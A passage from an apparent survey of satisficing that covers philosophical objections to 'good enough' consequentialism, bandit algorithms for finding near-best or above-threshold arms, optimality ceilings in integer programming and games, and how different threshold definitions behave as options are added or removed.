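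- Absolute level: there is a number n such that an act is right if and only if it has a utility of at least n or maximizes utility.
- Comparative: there is a number n above zero such that an act is right if and only if its utility plus n is at least the utility of a maximizing alternative.

The second clause of the absolute-level principle is the usual fallback: if no option reaches the level, the person must take the best one, so someone in a hopeless situation can still act rightly. The comparative principle sets a fixed margin below the best option, written n instead of ε, whereas Hurka's rule requires a percentage of the possible improvement. A margin of 30 permits someone to ignore a pain of 20 completely, but the 80% rule still requires relief of at least 16.

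Bradley objects that every version permits an agent to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose a group of people will end up at 90 if you do nothing, and you can press a button that reduces this to 60. The absolute-level principle with n = 60 and the comparative principle with n = 30 both permit you to press it, even for no reason. Hurka said only that a person in a good situation need not improve it, but a principle that depends only on the value of outcomes also permits the person to make it worse.

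The two principles differ in how much good they let someone destroy. An absolute level of 60 sets no limit on the loss, so if the group would otherwise have reached 1,000, you may still reduce it to 60. A margin of 30 limits the loss to 30 but permits it even in terrible circumstances. If the best possible outcome is worth 20, you may reduce it to −10. The absolute-level principle forbids any reduction in that case, because its second clause requires the best outcome when none reaches 60.

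In one of Mulgan's examples, a runaway trolley with ten passengers is heading for a cliff. Mary, on a bridge over the line, can stop it by throwing down a heavy sandbag or by shooting a bystander, Bob, so that his body falls onto the track. Under satisficing consequentialism, she may shoot Bob if saving ten people while killing one counts as good enough, even though the sandbag would save everyone. A maximizing consequentialist forbids this because the sandbag has better results. A satisficing consequentialist cannot simply reply that killing is worse than failing to save, because consequentialism gives that distinction no weight of its own.

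### Replies that appeal to cost

John Turri replies that an outcome is not good enough if the agent could have done better without any real sacrifice. Mary then has to use the sandbag, and Achilles has to help everyone. Turri thinks this requirement isn't too demanding in any interesting sense, since the agent gives up nothing important by meeting it.

Rogers develops this idea by testing a series of principles. The first forbids the agent to leave things worse than they were before. This rules out some harmful acts, but Rogers gives a counterexample. A man called Smith eats a cookie, which prevents an outcome in which he would have had the same pleasure and other people would have had more. The principle allows this because nothing gets worse than it was, even though Smith has blocked a benefit to others for no reason.

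Bradley had already considered a principle that permits a good-enough act when every better one would involve a personal sacrifice. He accepted that this rules out preventing good for no reason, but objected that it allows reasons that are far too weak, such as preventing a great benefit to others to avoid a scratch. Rogers therefore requires the sacrifice to be significant in comparison with what is at stake. In his final version, it also matters whether the better outcome is appreciably better, given the effort it would take. He admits he has no precise way to judge when a sacrifice is significant enough.

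Under Chappell's simpler rule, people should do the best they can without taking on an undue burden. More exactly, an act is permissible if it does at least as much good as every alternative that is either acceptably burdensome or no more burdensome than the act itself. Suppose any cost up to $1,000 is acceptable and a donor has four options.

| People helped | Cost to the donor | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|
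| 5 | $100 | No, because the same money could help 10 |
| 10 | $100 | Yes, because this is the most good at an acceptable cost |
| 15 | $50,000 | No, because the same money could help 20 |
| 20 | $50,000 | Yes, but it goes beyond duty |

This rule never permits anyone to prevent good for no reason. But it isn't a threshold on value, because it permits helping 10 people but not helping 15. The donor maximizes among the options with an acceptable cost, and may choose a costlier option only if it does the most good available at that cost.

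The rule needs a way to decide which burdens are acceptable. Chappell suggests asking how much effort a person must be willing to make to count as adequately concerned about others. Someone who makes less effort than that deserves blame, and someone who makes more goes beyond duty. This gives a reason for the cutoff but doesn't specify a numerical value.

Another difficulty is that if a person may decline to spend $50,000 on saving a life, it seems that he may also kill someone to avoid losing $50,000. Chappell answers that a killer is usually vividly aware of the victim, while the people whom a donor fails to help are out of sight. Ignoring a need in plain view shows less concern for others, so killing is usually more blameworthy. This explains the typical case, but it makes the rule against killing depend on facts about human attention that may not always hold.

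Mulgan also objects that a view is no longer consequentialist if it defines duties by how much the agent must sacrifice, because duties then don't depend only on outcomes. Rogers disputes this. Whether or not such views count as consequentialist, under all three replies a good enough outcome is no longer sufficient to make an act right.

### Choosing less for no competing reason

Tucker makes the same distinction in *How to Think About Satisficing*. He uses the term "motivated submaximizer" for someone who wants as much good as possible but accepts less because of a competing consideration, such as another person's rights. A satisficer accepts less because she is aiming only for a good enough result and has found one. Tucker argues that most defences of satisficing, including Slote's, really defend motivated submaximization.

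Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, explains why the purer form seems irrational. He accepts that people can sensibly end a search at the first satisfactory option. But suppose a house seller receives offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time. Both are satisfactory, and she prefers the larger. She can't justify taking the smaller one by saying that it is satisfactory, because the larger one is too.

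Tucker replies that a reason can justify a choice, by making it acceptable, or require it, by making the alternatives unacceptable unless something else counts in their favour. He suggests that the value of a better option always justifies choosing it, but requires choosing it only when the alternative is not good enough. A person who can have 9,000,001 units of well-being may therefore choose 9,000,000. Her reason is the 9,000,000 units, and she does not need to show that the smaller amount is preferable.

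This version uses a fixed level, since Tucker counts an option as good enough if the person flourishes in it. It answers the objection that a satisficer has no reason for her choice. It does less to answer Bradley's cases, because it would still justify pressing a button that takes away other people's well-being, as long as they continue to flourish. Tucker finds no successful argument for or against this kind of satisficing.

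### Choices with no best option

Maximizing also has a problem when every option is worse than some other. Schmidtz retells an example by John Pollock in which an immortal owns a bottle of EverBetter Wine. The wine improves so quickly that he would always do better to wait another day, but if he always waits, he never drinks it. Tucker gives a similar case in which a genie offers a person any amount of well-being they name.

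If a right choice must be at least as good as every alternative, each of these choices is wrong. Roy Sorensen accepts a similar conclusion about rationality. Others, including Pollock, Slote and Schmidtz, think a person can rationally settle on something very good. Schmidtz suggests that the immortal could decide to drink the wine by the end of the year and then choose New Year's Eve. Choosing some date is better than waiting for ever, even though New Year's Eve is not the best possible date. The deadline also makes one of the remaining dates the best option.

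Tucker denies that such cases support satisficing, because the immortal may want the best wine he can get and settle for less only because no wine is best. The definitions of "good enough" still give very different answers in these cases, depending on how the wine's value increases. The table shows which days count as good enough if the wine's value on day n is n, which has no upper limit, or 100 − 100/n, which approaches 100 without reaching it.

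| Threshold | Value n | Value 100 − 100/n |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level of 95 | day 95 onwards | day 20 onwards |
| Margin of 5 below V* | none | day 20 onwards |
| 95% of V* | none | day 20 onwards |
| Top 1%, if D is a daily coin toss | day 7 onwards | day 7 onwards |

When the values have no upper limit, V* is infinite. The wine's value on any given day is finite, so it never comes within a finite margin of V* or reaches a positive fraction of it. Every choice is therefore wrong on the comparative reading, just as it is under maximizing. A fixed level still works, because the immortal can wait until the wine reaches it.

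A top-quantile cutoff works only with a suitable base distribution. Infinitely many days can't all have the same probability, because the total would be either zero or infinite instead of 1. D must therefore give some days more probability than others. In the table, D describes someone who tosses a coin each day and drinks the wine at the first heads, so half the probability falls on day 1, a quarter on day 2 and so on. If the daily chance of drinking is 1% instead, the top 1% starts at day 459, although the wine is the same and only the arbitrary choice of D has changed.

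The fixed level is partly arbitrary too. It can be based on a need, such as enough well-being for a flourishing life, but a person who asks the genie for exactly that much gives up an unlimited amount more and gains nothing in return. A higher level would always give a better result, so choosing the level by its results is another choice with no best option.

When the values approach a limit, the relative thresholds work again, because V* is 100 even though no day reaches it. Bradley's comparative principle refers to a maximizing alternative, which does not exist here, but a small change lets it refer to V* instead. His absolute-level principle has a more serious problem if n is 100 or more. No day reaches the level or maximizes utility, so both clauses fail and every choice is wrong, even drinking the wine on day 1,000 at a value of 99.9. The second clause could instead accept any option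 within a small margin of V*, but the absolute-level view would then depend on a relative threshold whenever the level cannot be reached.

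## Which definitions require an estimate of the best achievable value

A threshold can refer to the best achievable value, V*, without the agent having to know V*. Whether the agent needs an estimate depends on what it is trying to do:

- **Choosing:** the agent ends up with an option that is in fact acceptable.
- **Verifying:** the agent can show that its option is acceptable.
- **Setting:** the agent or its designer picks a sensible level, margin, fraction or share.

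### The three tasks

An agent never needs to know V* to choose an acceptable option. In the ten-option example, whose values run from 12 to 90, an agent that picks at random has a 40% chance of getting an option worth at least 60. Such an option is acceptable under every definition that sets the threshold at 60, even if the agent doesn't know this.

The definitions differ most in how many options an agent has to examine to verify that one is satisfactory. With a fixed level of 60, an agent holding the option worth 61 only has to examine that option. To verify that this option is in the top 40%, the agent can examine the six options worth less, since at most three of the ten can then be better. To verify that it is within 30 of the best, the agent has to examine all ten, because the last one might be worth 1,000.

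It is easier to show that an option fails a relative threshold than to show that it passes. Every option the agent finds sets a lower limit on V*, so with a margin of 30, the option worth 48 fails as soon as the agent finds the one worth 82. But the agent cannot show that an option passes by comparing it with the best one found so far, because V* may be higher. An agent that has seen only the options worth 40 and 61, and treats 61 as V*, will use a threshold of 31 and wrongly accept the option worth 40.

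If the threshold is a fixed level, such as 100, finding one option that reaches it proves that the level is attainable. But to prove that no option reaches it, the agent needs to know that the best achievable value, V*, is below 100.

A designer can set a fixed level without an estimate of V* if the level comes from an outside need. Otherwise, a rough estimate of V* helps the designer avoid a level that every option meets or that no option meets. Setting a level that only the best option meets also requires an estimate of the second-best value. The designer can derive a margin from the loss the agent is willing to accept, and a share from the agent's attitude to a base distribution, so neither choice requires an estimate of V*.

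| Threshold | Choosing | Verifying | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | V* not needed | V* not needed | V* not needed if the level comes from an outside need; otherwise a rough estimate helps |
| Margin below the best | V* not needed | upper limit on V* | V* not needed if the agent knows what loss it can accept |
| Fraction of the best | V* not needed | upper limit on V* | V* not needed if the agent knows what proportional loss it can accept |
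| Fraction of the range | V* not needed | upper limit on V* | V* not needed if the agent knows what share of the range it can give up |
| Top-quantile cutoff | V* not needed | upper limit on the cutoff, not on V* | V* not needed, but the agent needs a base distribution |

A threshold set at a fraction of the range also depends on the worst value, but this adds little difficulty. A higher worst value raises the threshold, so the agent needs an upper limit on the worst value. It can use the value of any option it has seen. Suppose it knows that V* is at most 100 and has seen an option worth 20. A threshold 8/13 of the way up the range is then at most 20 + 8/13 × 80, or about 69, so an option worth 70 passes even though the agent knows neither end of the range exactly.

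### Near-best arms with and without proof

In a bandit problem, choosing an arm and verifying the choice take different numbers of trials. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson define two goals for an algorithm seeking an arm within ε of the best. Here δ is the error probability that the agent allows, whereas in the earlier bandit examples it was a distance below a level.

- Verifiable: the algorithm must stop and name an arm, and with probability at least 1 − δ that arm is within ε of the best.
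- Unverifiable: the algorithm names its current favourite after every trial. With probability at least 1 − δ, there comes a point after which every favourite is within ε of the best. The algorithm doesn't have to recognise that point.

To meet the verifiable goal reliably, whatever the arms are worth, an algorithm must almost always try every arm. Suppose it stops and names a near-best arm while another arm is still untried. If the untried arm were far better than all the others, the algorithm would have made the same observations and named the same arm, which would have been the wrong answer.

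The minimum number of trials for the verifiable goal is roughly

ln(1/δ) × (m/ε² + sum of 1/(V* − V(a))² over the arms that do not qualify)

where m is the number of arms within ε of the best. Arms far below the best are cheap to rule out, but they still need at least one trial each. Having more good arms does not help, because each of them adds about 1/ε² to the sum.

Having more good arms reduces the number of trials needed for the unverifiable goal. If 500 of 10,000 arms are good, a random selection of 20 contains at least one good arm with a probability of about 64%. In general, if m of n arms are good, the agent needs to consider on the order of n/m arms. If the 500 good arms are equally good and exceed the rest by exactly ε, then for a constant error probability the agent needs on the order of 20/ε² trials without proof and 10,000/ε² with proof. If half the arms are good, the number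 of trials needed without proof does not grow with n.

An agent rarely knows m, so it does not know how many arms to consider. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson's algorithm therefore works with random groups of two arms, then four, then eight, and so on. It cycles through the groups opened so far, each time pulling the arm with the highest optimistic estimate in that group. Its current choice is the arm with the highest cautious estimate in any group. Small groups produce a reasonable choice quickly, and a better arm from a larger group replaces it once there is enough evidence.

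A group of n/m arms is often too small, even though it will probably contain a good arm. With 20 of the 10,000 arms, the only good one may barely qualify, and the agent may need a huge number of trials to distinguish it from arms that narrowly miss. With 100 arms, the agent can expect one from the top 100, which may be much easier to recognise. The algorithm is guaranteed to do nearly as well as if it had started with the best group size.

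If the agent did know m, it could verify its choice without knowing V* or trying every arm. For example, if it knew that 500 of 10,000 arms were within ε of the best, it could treat the margin as a top-5% cutoff. If a single trial revealed an arm's exact value, the best of 59 random arms would then meet that cutoff with 95% probability.

### Confirming arms above a fixed level

If m of the n arms are above a fixed level, the agent can find and confirm one of them after considering on the order of n/m arms. It confirms an arm when a cautious estimate of its average reaches the level, and untried arms don't affect the result. To find k such arms, it needs to consider about k × n/m arms.

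Katz-Samuels and Jamieson illustrate this with a search for fruit-fly genes that inhibit a virus. The original laboratory measured 13,071 genes twice each, then the 1,000 most extreme another 12 times, about 38,000 measurements in total. The level came from infected cells in which every gene was still active, so the researchers did not need to know how strong the strongest gene was. In a simulation based on these data, Katz-Samuels and Jamieson's algorithm needed far fewer measurements to identify genes than an algorithm designed to find all of them. Their main guarantee is that, on average, at most a fraction 2δ of the arms on the list are below the level.

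*Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (2025) describes finding arms above a fixed level as an "even weaker notion" than finding arms close to the best. The agent does have less to prove, but fewer arms may qualify. If V* is 0.9, for example, a fixed level of 0.85 admits fewer arms than a margin of 0.2 below V*. Arms close to the level are also hard to classify, so an agent has to decide whether to keep testing them or gather more evidence on an arm that looks clearly good.

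### A test on 9,061 captions

Katz-Samuels and Jamieson tested the unverifiable goal on a *New Yorker* caption contest from December 2018, which had 9,061 captions and about 155 votes for each. They treated the share of a caption's voters who found it at least somewhat funny as its true average, then simulated each vote as 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise.

They compared their algorithm with LUCB, a standard algorithm for the verifiable goal, over 3 million simulated votes. LUCB also recommends a caption at every stage, so they could record the last time each algorithm recommended one outside a given margin. For a wide range of margins, their algorithm settled on good captions several orders of magnitude sooner than LUCB.

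Proof required many more votes. LUCB needed several million to certify a caption as within about 0.32 of the best, which means that the share of voters who find it funny might be up to 32 percentage points lower than for the best caption. The real contest collected about 1.4 million votes, too few to certify even that with LUCB.

The speed advantage comes from a simulation of one contest. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson used a version of the algorithm there that discards some groups early to save votes, and they acknowledge that their proven limit on the number of trials does not cover this shortcut.

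An agent without a certificate cannot tell when to stop, so Katz-Samuels and Jamieson also describe an algorithm that alternates between their method and LUCB and stops when LUCB certifies an arm. The agent can act on the current favourite from the start. It may settle on an arm within 0.05 of the best long before it can prove that the arm is within 0.3.

### Choosing without a margin

An algorithm can find near-best arms without being given a margin. Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, analyse Sequential Halving, which divides a fixed number of trials into rounds. In each round it tries all the remaining arms equally often, then drops the half with the lower average rewards. With 10,000 arms, one remains after 14 rounds.

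Sequential Halving uses no value of ε, m or δ, and no estimate of V*. The margin ε appears only in the analysis by Zhao and colleagues, who give an upper bound on the probability that the last remaining arm is more than ε below the best, for every ε at once. They also designed a version that starts with random subsets of the arms, so it can work with fewer trials than arms. Existing algorithms for the verifiable goal can give no guarantee in that situation.

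The number of arms may then hardly matter. If the arms' averages are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, about a tenth of them are within 0.1 of the best, whether there are 100 arms or a million. Zhao and colleagues show that for this and similar patterns, the number of trials needed is on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors in the number of arms. But if the best arm is far better than the rest, the agent has to look through most of the arms to find it.

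### Finding an arm in the top share

A top-quantile cutoff avoids this problem, because one exceptional arm among 10,000 barely affects the top 5%. *Exploring k out of Top ρ Fraction of Arms in Stochastic Bandits* (Ren, Liu and Shroff, 2018) compares how many samples an agent needs to find an arm above the cutoff when it knows the cutoff and when it does not. The paper's ρ is the share written here as q. The agent may return an arm up to ε below the cutoff, so ε here is a tolerance for measurement error instead of a margin below V*.

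With the cutoff known, the task is much like finding an arm above a fixed level. Ren and colleagues use the following method to find one arm:

1. Draw enough random arms to include one from the top share with a probability of at least 2/3. For the top 5%, this takes 22 arms.
2. Compare them roughly and keep the one that looks best.
3. Test that arm against the cutoff, with enough trials to keep the chance of a wrong decision to about δ. If it fails, start again with new arms.

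The method takes at most four rounds on average. Only the last step needs high confidence, and it tests a single arm, so the cost of finding a good arm and the cost of high confidence add up:

trials with the cutoff known: about (1/q + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

When the cutoff is unknown, the agent cannot tell whether the best arm it has drawn is good enough or whether it has only drawn poor ones. It needs enough arms to make the second possibility unlikely, so the two costs multiply:

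minimum trials with the cutoff unknown: about (1/q) × ln(1/δ) / ε²

For q = δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 60, close to the 59 draws needed when each draw reveals an option's exact value. The extra factor of 1/ε² comes from the trials needed to estimate each arm's average.

The algorithms that Ren and colleagues list for an unknown cutoff need more than this minimum, because ln(1/δ) appears twice in their bounds. Gong and Sellke (2023), in *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits*, explain that such algorithms test many arms to be sure of including a good one, and test each arm many times to be sure of its value. Their own algorithm separates these steps by first testing many arms briefly to estimate the cutoff, then testing new arms thoroughly, one at a time, until one passes. This replaces one factor of ln(1/δ) with ln(1/q).

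The table gives the leading terms, without constants, for two error probabilities. The last row covers finding and verifying an arm within ε of the best among 10,000, for which the leading term is n × ln(1/δ) / ε².

| Goal | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5%, cutoff known | 23/ε² | 27/ε² |
| Top 5%, cutoff unknown: minimum | 60/ε² | 138/ε² |
| Top 5%, cutoff unknown: Ren and colleagues | 180/ε² | 954/ε² |
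| Top 5%, cutoff unknown: Gong and Sellke | 180/ε² | 414/ε² |
| Within ε of the best of 10,000 | 30,000/ε² | 69,000/ε² |

Knowing the cutoff reduces the minimum by a factor of about 2.6 at δ = 0.05, which is small compared with the factor of 500 between the top 5% and the near-best arm. Gong and Sellke's improvement appears only when δ < q, because the two logarithms are equal when δ = q.

The omitted constants can be large. At q = δ = 0.05, Ren and colleagues' method for an unknown cutoff begins by drawing about 3,400 arms, not 60. The entries therefore show how sampling requirements grow, but an agent could not use them to plan an experiment. Ren and colleagues also prove their minimums only for error probabilities below about 8 in a million. For an unknown cutoff, however, Gong and Sellke cite an earlier proof of the minimum that covers any q and δ below 0.1.

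Knowing the cutoff matters less if the agent needs many good arms, because the agent can estimate it once and use it for all of them. Ren and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to hire 100 people from the top 5% of more than 10,000 applicants. With a very large pool and δ = 0.05, the leading terms are about 2,760/ε² if the cutoff is known and between 2,820/ε² and 2,940/ε² if it is unknown.

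### Estimating a cutoff with infinitely many arms

Gong and Sellke study an endless supply of arms, each drawn at random from the same unknown distribution. In general, an agent cannot be guaranteed to find an arm within ε of the best, because such arms can be arbitrarily rare. If one arm in a billion is worth 0.9 and the rest are worth 0.5, the agent will probably never find an arm worth 0.9, but the cutoff for the top 5% is 0.5 whether or not such arms exist.

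Even a cutoff can be impossible to estimate exactly. Suppose slightly more than half the arms are worth 0.4 and the others are worth 0.2. The cutoff for the top half is 0.4. If slightly fewer than half were worth 0.4, the cutoff would be 0.2. When the shares are close enough to a half, no practical number of trials can distinguish the two cases.

Gong and Sellke's algorithm therefore allows some error in the share as well as in the value. It is designed to produce an estimate between the cutoffs for the top share q and the top q/2, give or take ε/3. An estimate in that range is high enough to exclude arms well below the top share, and at least a share q/2 of the arms can pass.

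The trial numbers for Gong and Sellke's algorithm are averages, so a few runs may take much longer. With a strict limit of N trials, they find that the lowest possible failure probability falls roughly as exp(−cN/(ln N)²), even when the agent knows the cutoff. The constant c depends on the cutoff and the tolerance but not on q. Under mild conditions, estimating the cutoff therefore adds a negligible amount to the number of trials needed when the limit is strict and the failure probability must be extremely small. Most of the trials are used to check that the chosen arm is not a bad one that did well by chance.

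### Certificates from an upper limit

An agent has to try every arm to verify a margin because nothing limits how good an untried arm can be. If something does, the agent may need to examine only one option. Suppose it can prove that V* is at most U. Then:

- an option worth at least U − ε is within ε of the best
- an option worth at least c × U is worth at least a fraction c of the best

A solution worth 95 under a proven ceiling of 100 is within 5 of the best and worth at least 95% of it. The agent does not have to know the exact best value, V*, which could be anywhere from 95 to 100. Similarly, if every arm gives a reward of either 1 or 0, no arm can average more than 1, so an arm known to average 0.97 is within 0.05 of the best, even if the agent has tried no other arm.

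Integer programming relies on such ceilings. It deals with problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as choosing which projects to fund when none can be funded in part. Suppose there are three projects and a budget of 10.

| Project | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 50 |
| B | 4 | 36 |
| C | 3 | 24 |

Funding A and B costs 9 and gives a value of 86. The agent can find an upper bound on the best value by supposing that partial funding is allowed. The best plan would then fund A, B and a third of C, for a value of 50 + 36 + 8 = 94. Every real plan would still be allowed, so no real plan can be worth more than 94, and the plan worth 86 is within 8 of the best.

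The agent can lower the ceiling by dividing the problem into cases. Without C, the best possible value is 86. With C, the remaining budget of 7 covers A and half of B, for a total of 24 + 50 + 18 = 92. The ceiling for the whole problem is the higher of the two, 92. Dividing the cases further lowers it again.

| Cases considered | Ceiling | Proven limit on the shortfall of the plan worth 86 |
|---|---|---|
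| None | 94 | 8 |
| With and without C | 92 | 6 |
| Also with and without B, if C is funded | 90 | 4 |
| Also with and without A, if B and C are funded | 86 | 0 |

The optimality gap is the difference between the ceiling and the value of the best plan found so far. An agent with a margin of 8 can stop at once, while one with a margin of 5 has to consider two divisions. The first plan was already the best, so the second agent's extra work only proved that the plan was within its margin. The gap is only an upper limit on the true shortfall, so a loose ceiling can keep an agent searching long after it has found the best plan.

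The same ceiling helps an agent with a fixed level when no plan is good enough. If the level is 95, the first ceiling of 94 shows that no plan can reach it, even before the agent knows which plan is best. If the level is 80, the agent can accept the plan worth 86 without using a ceiling.

### Satisficing in quantitative games

In *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games*, Bansal, Chatterjee and Vardi (2021) study a setting in which the agent also faces an opponent. Two players move a token around a network of states, and each move has a cost. One player wants a low total cost and the other a high one. With a discount factor d, each move counts 1/d times as much as the one before. The optimal cost W is the lowest total that the player who wants a low cost can guarantee.

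The satisficing question is whether the first player has a strategy that keeps the total cost at or below a fixed threshold v, whatever the opponent does. The threshold might come from a physical limit such as battery life.

Value iteration, a standard way to find W, calculates the optimal cost of a game that lasts one move, then two moves, and so on. If no single move costs more than μ or less than −μ, the result after k moves is within

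μ / ((d − 1) × d^(k−1))

of W, because that is the most that all later moves can add or subtract. The player can stop as soon as v falls outside these bounds.

Suppose d = 2, μ = 5 and v = 3. After five moves, the result is within about 0.31 of W. If W is 2, the upper bound is at most about 2.63, so the player knows, without calculating W exactly, that a cost of 3 is achievable. If W is 2.99, it may take 11 moves for the bounds to exclude the threshold. If W is exactly 3, the bounds never exclude it, and the player must continue until it can determine W itself.

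Bansal and colleagues conclude that stopping early gives no improvement in the worst case. The player also can't predict how long the calculation will take, because that depends on the distance between v and W, which is unknown at the start. In their experiments, the running time varied greatly with the threshold and was longest when the threshold was near the optimal cost.

When the discount factor is a whole number, they can answer the question without bounding W at all. Their method keeps a running score of how far the accumulated cost is above or below the threshold. In the example, where moves have whole-number costs between −5 and 5, it works as follows:

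1. After the first move, the score is that move's cost minus 3.
2. After each later move, the score is twice the old score plus the move's cost. Doubling keeps the score in the units of the current move, since later moves count for less.
3. If the score rises above 5, even the cheapest possible future cannot bring the total down to 3, so the player has failed. If it falls to −5 or below, even the most expensive future cannot push the total above 3, so the player has succeeded.

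If the first two moves cost 5 and 4, for example, the score goes from 2 to 8. The accumulated cost is 5 + 4/2 = 7, and later moves can subtract at most 2.5, so the total will be at least 4.5. While the outcome is undecided, the score must be one of the ten whole numbers from −4 to 5. The satisficing question is therefore whether the first player can keep the score from ever exceeding 5.

For fixed move costs and a fixed threshold, the score method takes time proportional to the number of states and possible moves. Value iteration takes at least on the order of that many steps per round, and the number of rounds can grow with the number of states. Bansal and colleagues compared the methods on about 290 games, ranging from 3 to more than 50,000 states. Value iteration found the optimal cost only in games with fewer than 200 states, while the score method solved much larger ones.

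Requiring a whole-number discount factor is a serious restriction, because each move must then count at most half as much as the one before. A player who values each move 1% less than the last has a discount factor of about 1.01. The score can then take infinitely many values between success and failure, so this player has to go back to value iteration and its bounds on the optimal cost.

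## What happens when options are added

An agent can gain options while its knowledge and skill stay the same, as when another seller enters a market. Under some definitions, the new option can change which of the old ones are acceptable.

### One new option

Suppose an eleventh option, worth 300, joins the ten worth between 12 and 90. The fixed level stays at 60, so five options now pass. A margin of 30 puts the threshold at 270, and a fraction of two thirds puts it at 200, so under either rule only the newcomer passes. Forty per cent of eleven options is 4.4, so the top 40% has room for four whole options: those worth 70, 82, 90 and 300. The option worth 61 drops out. (A quantilizer would still choose it about 9% of the time, to fill the remaining 0.4 of a place.)

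The effect of adding an option depends on where it ranks. The table shows which options pass after the agent gains one option. The middle column covers three relative thresholds (30 below the best, 2/3 of the best and 8/13 of the range), which give the same result in every row.

| Value of the new option | Fixed level of 60 | Relative thresholds | Top 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61, 70, 82, 90 | 61, 70, 82, 90 | 61, 70, 82, 90 |
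| 75 | 61, 70, 75, 82, 90 | 61, 70, 75, 82, 90 | 70, 75, 82, 90 |
| 100 | 61, 70, 82, 90, 100 | 70, 82, 90, 100 | 70, 82, 90, 100 |
| 300 | 61, 70, 82, 90, 300 | 300 | 70, 82, 90, 300 |

If the threshold is a margin below the best value or a fraction of it, a new option changes the status of an old one only when the new option is better than all the existing ones. The threshold then rises with the new option's value, so a single option recorded with far too high a value can disqualify all the others. The top 40% is the same whether the new option is worth 100 or 300, but it also changes when the new option is worth 75, even though the best value stays at 90.

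An agent that picks at random from its acceptable options averaged 75.75 before the option worth 300 was added. It now averages 120.6 with the fixed level, 135.5 with the top 40%, and 300 with the margin or the fraction. With the fixed level, it may still take the option worth 61, which is 239 less than the best.

### Can removing options make an acceptable one unacceptable?

A standard test of selection rules in choice theory requires that an option acceptable in one set remain acceptable in any subset that contains it. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, calls this condition contraction and traces it to work by Chernoff and Sen.

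A fixed level passes the test because whether V(a) ≥ t does not depend on the other options. The version that accepts the best option when none reaches t also passes, because its threshold is the smaller of t and V*, and removing options can never raise that.

A margin passes for the same reason: if V* falls or stays the same, so does V* − ε. A fraction c of a positive best value passes too, since c × V* moves in the same direction as V*.

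Under a top-quantile cutoff, removing a bad option can make an acceptable option unacceptable. The four options worth at least 61 are the top 40% of the original ten. Without the worst option, worth 12, those four make up 44% of the remaining nine. Only three options now fit in the top 40%, so the option worth 61 becomes unacceptable.

A threshold set at a fraction of the range also fails, because it depends on the worst value as well as the best. Without the option worth 12, the worst value is 20, and a threshold 8/13 of the way from worst to best rises from 60 to about 63, which again excludes the option worth 61.

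Someone who controls the list can exploit these failures. An estate agent who wants a client to accept the house worth 55 can add three houses worth less than 12. The list then has 13 houses, so the top 40% includes five. If the client instead uses the fraction of the range, adding just one house worth −100 lowers the threshold to about 17, and even the house worth 20 passes.

Adding options can shift a quantile cutoff unless the distribution behind it does not depend on the list of options. For example, a client who accepts any house that would have ranked in the top 40% of last year's sales is using a fixed level, because new listings don't change last year's sales.

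Other rank-based rules have similar problems. *On rationalizability of choice functions* points out that always choosing the median option violates most of the standard conditions on how choices may change when options are removed or added. From options worth 12, 20, 31, 40 and 48, an agent following this rule takes 31. If the two worst options are removed, it takes 40.

### Adding an option can separate two acceptable ones

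A second test is that when two options are both acceptable, adding a third should not make only one of them unacceptable. Margins fail this test. In *Monotone threshold representations*, Frick (2016) describes a shopper who ignores price differences of less than ten cents, and so finds sweets at $0.99 and $0.95 equally acceptable. When a third kind is added at $0.87, the sweets at $0.95 are still within ten cents of the cheapest, but those at $0.99 are not.

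A threshold set as a fraction of the best option's value fails in the same way. In the table, adding an option worth 100 excludes the one worth 61 but not the one worth 90. A fixed level with the usual fallback passes both tests. Frick notes that a rule that passes both is equivalent to maximizing some utility function. For a fixed level, this function is the smaller of V(a) and t, which treats all options above the level as equally good. Someone who saw only which options the agent accepts could take the agent for a maximizer with coarse preferences.

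A rule that passes the contraction test is not necessarily right for every agent. Tyson drops the condition to allow for people who find large sets confusing. In his example, four options have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The agent rejects the option worth 1 when only the best three are available, but accepts it when all four are, because with more options he fails to notice that the option worth 3 is better.

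Frick models this confusion as a margin that can widen, but never narrow, as the set grows. She cites a study by Malhotra in which people picked the option closest to their stated ideal 34% of the time when choosing from 15 options and 23% of the time when choosing from 25. That drop alone does not show a wider margin, since a larger set usually contains more options close to the best one. A top-quantile cutoff does not fit Frick's model. Adding the option worth 75 leaves the best value at 90 but puts the option worth 61 below the cutoff, so the effective margin narrows.

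### More draws from the same distribution

One new option can have any value. To see what happens as sets become large, suppose the agent's n options are independent draws from one distribution, which stays the same as n grows. The results depend on how quickly high values become rare, so the examples use three distributions:

- Uniform: values are spread evenly between 0 and 10.
- Exponential with mean 1: the share of values above v is e^(−v).
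- Pareto: the share of values above v is 1/v², for v of at least 1. Very high values are rare, but much less so than in the exponential case.

A fixed level accepts the same average share of the options however many there are, because each new option has the same chance of reaching it. A top-quantile cutoff accepts a constant share by definition. For relative thresholds, the share depends on how V* grows as options are added. According to *Extremes and Records* (2019), the best of n draws typically lies near the value that we expect just one of the draws to exceed.

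For exponential values, we expect n × e^(−v) options above v. This equals 1 when v is ln n, so the best value is typically about 6.9 among 1,000 options and 13.8 among a million. The number of acceptable options then follows:

margin ε: n × e^(−(ln n − ε)) = e^ε

fraction c: n × e^(−c × ln n) = n^(1−c)

When the threshold is a fixed margin below the best value, the number of acceptable options does not depend on n. Each tenfold increase in n raises both the best value and the threshold by about 2.3, and the higher threshold excludes as many old options as the new draws add. When the threshold is 2/3 of the best value, it rises by only about 1.5, so the number of acceptable options keeps growing, though more slowly than n.

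These formulas fix the best value at ln n. Averaging over its random variation leaves e^ε almost unchanged and multiplies n^(1−c) by a constant, about 0.90 when c is 2/3.

For n options with Pareto values, we expect n/v² to exceed v, so the best is typically near √n, or about 32 among 1,000 options and 1,000 among a million. The top values are so widely spaced that hardly any option besides the best reaches a threshold of √n − 1. A threshold of c√n, a fraction c of the typical best value, leaves about n/(c√n)² = 1/c² options, or 2.25 when c is 2/3, whatever n is.

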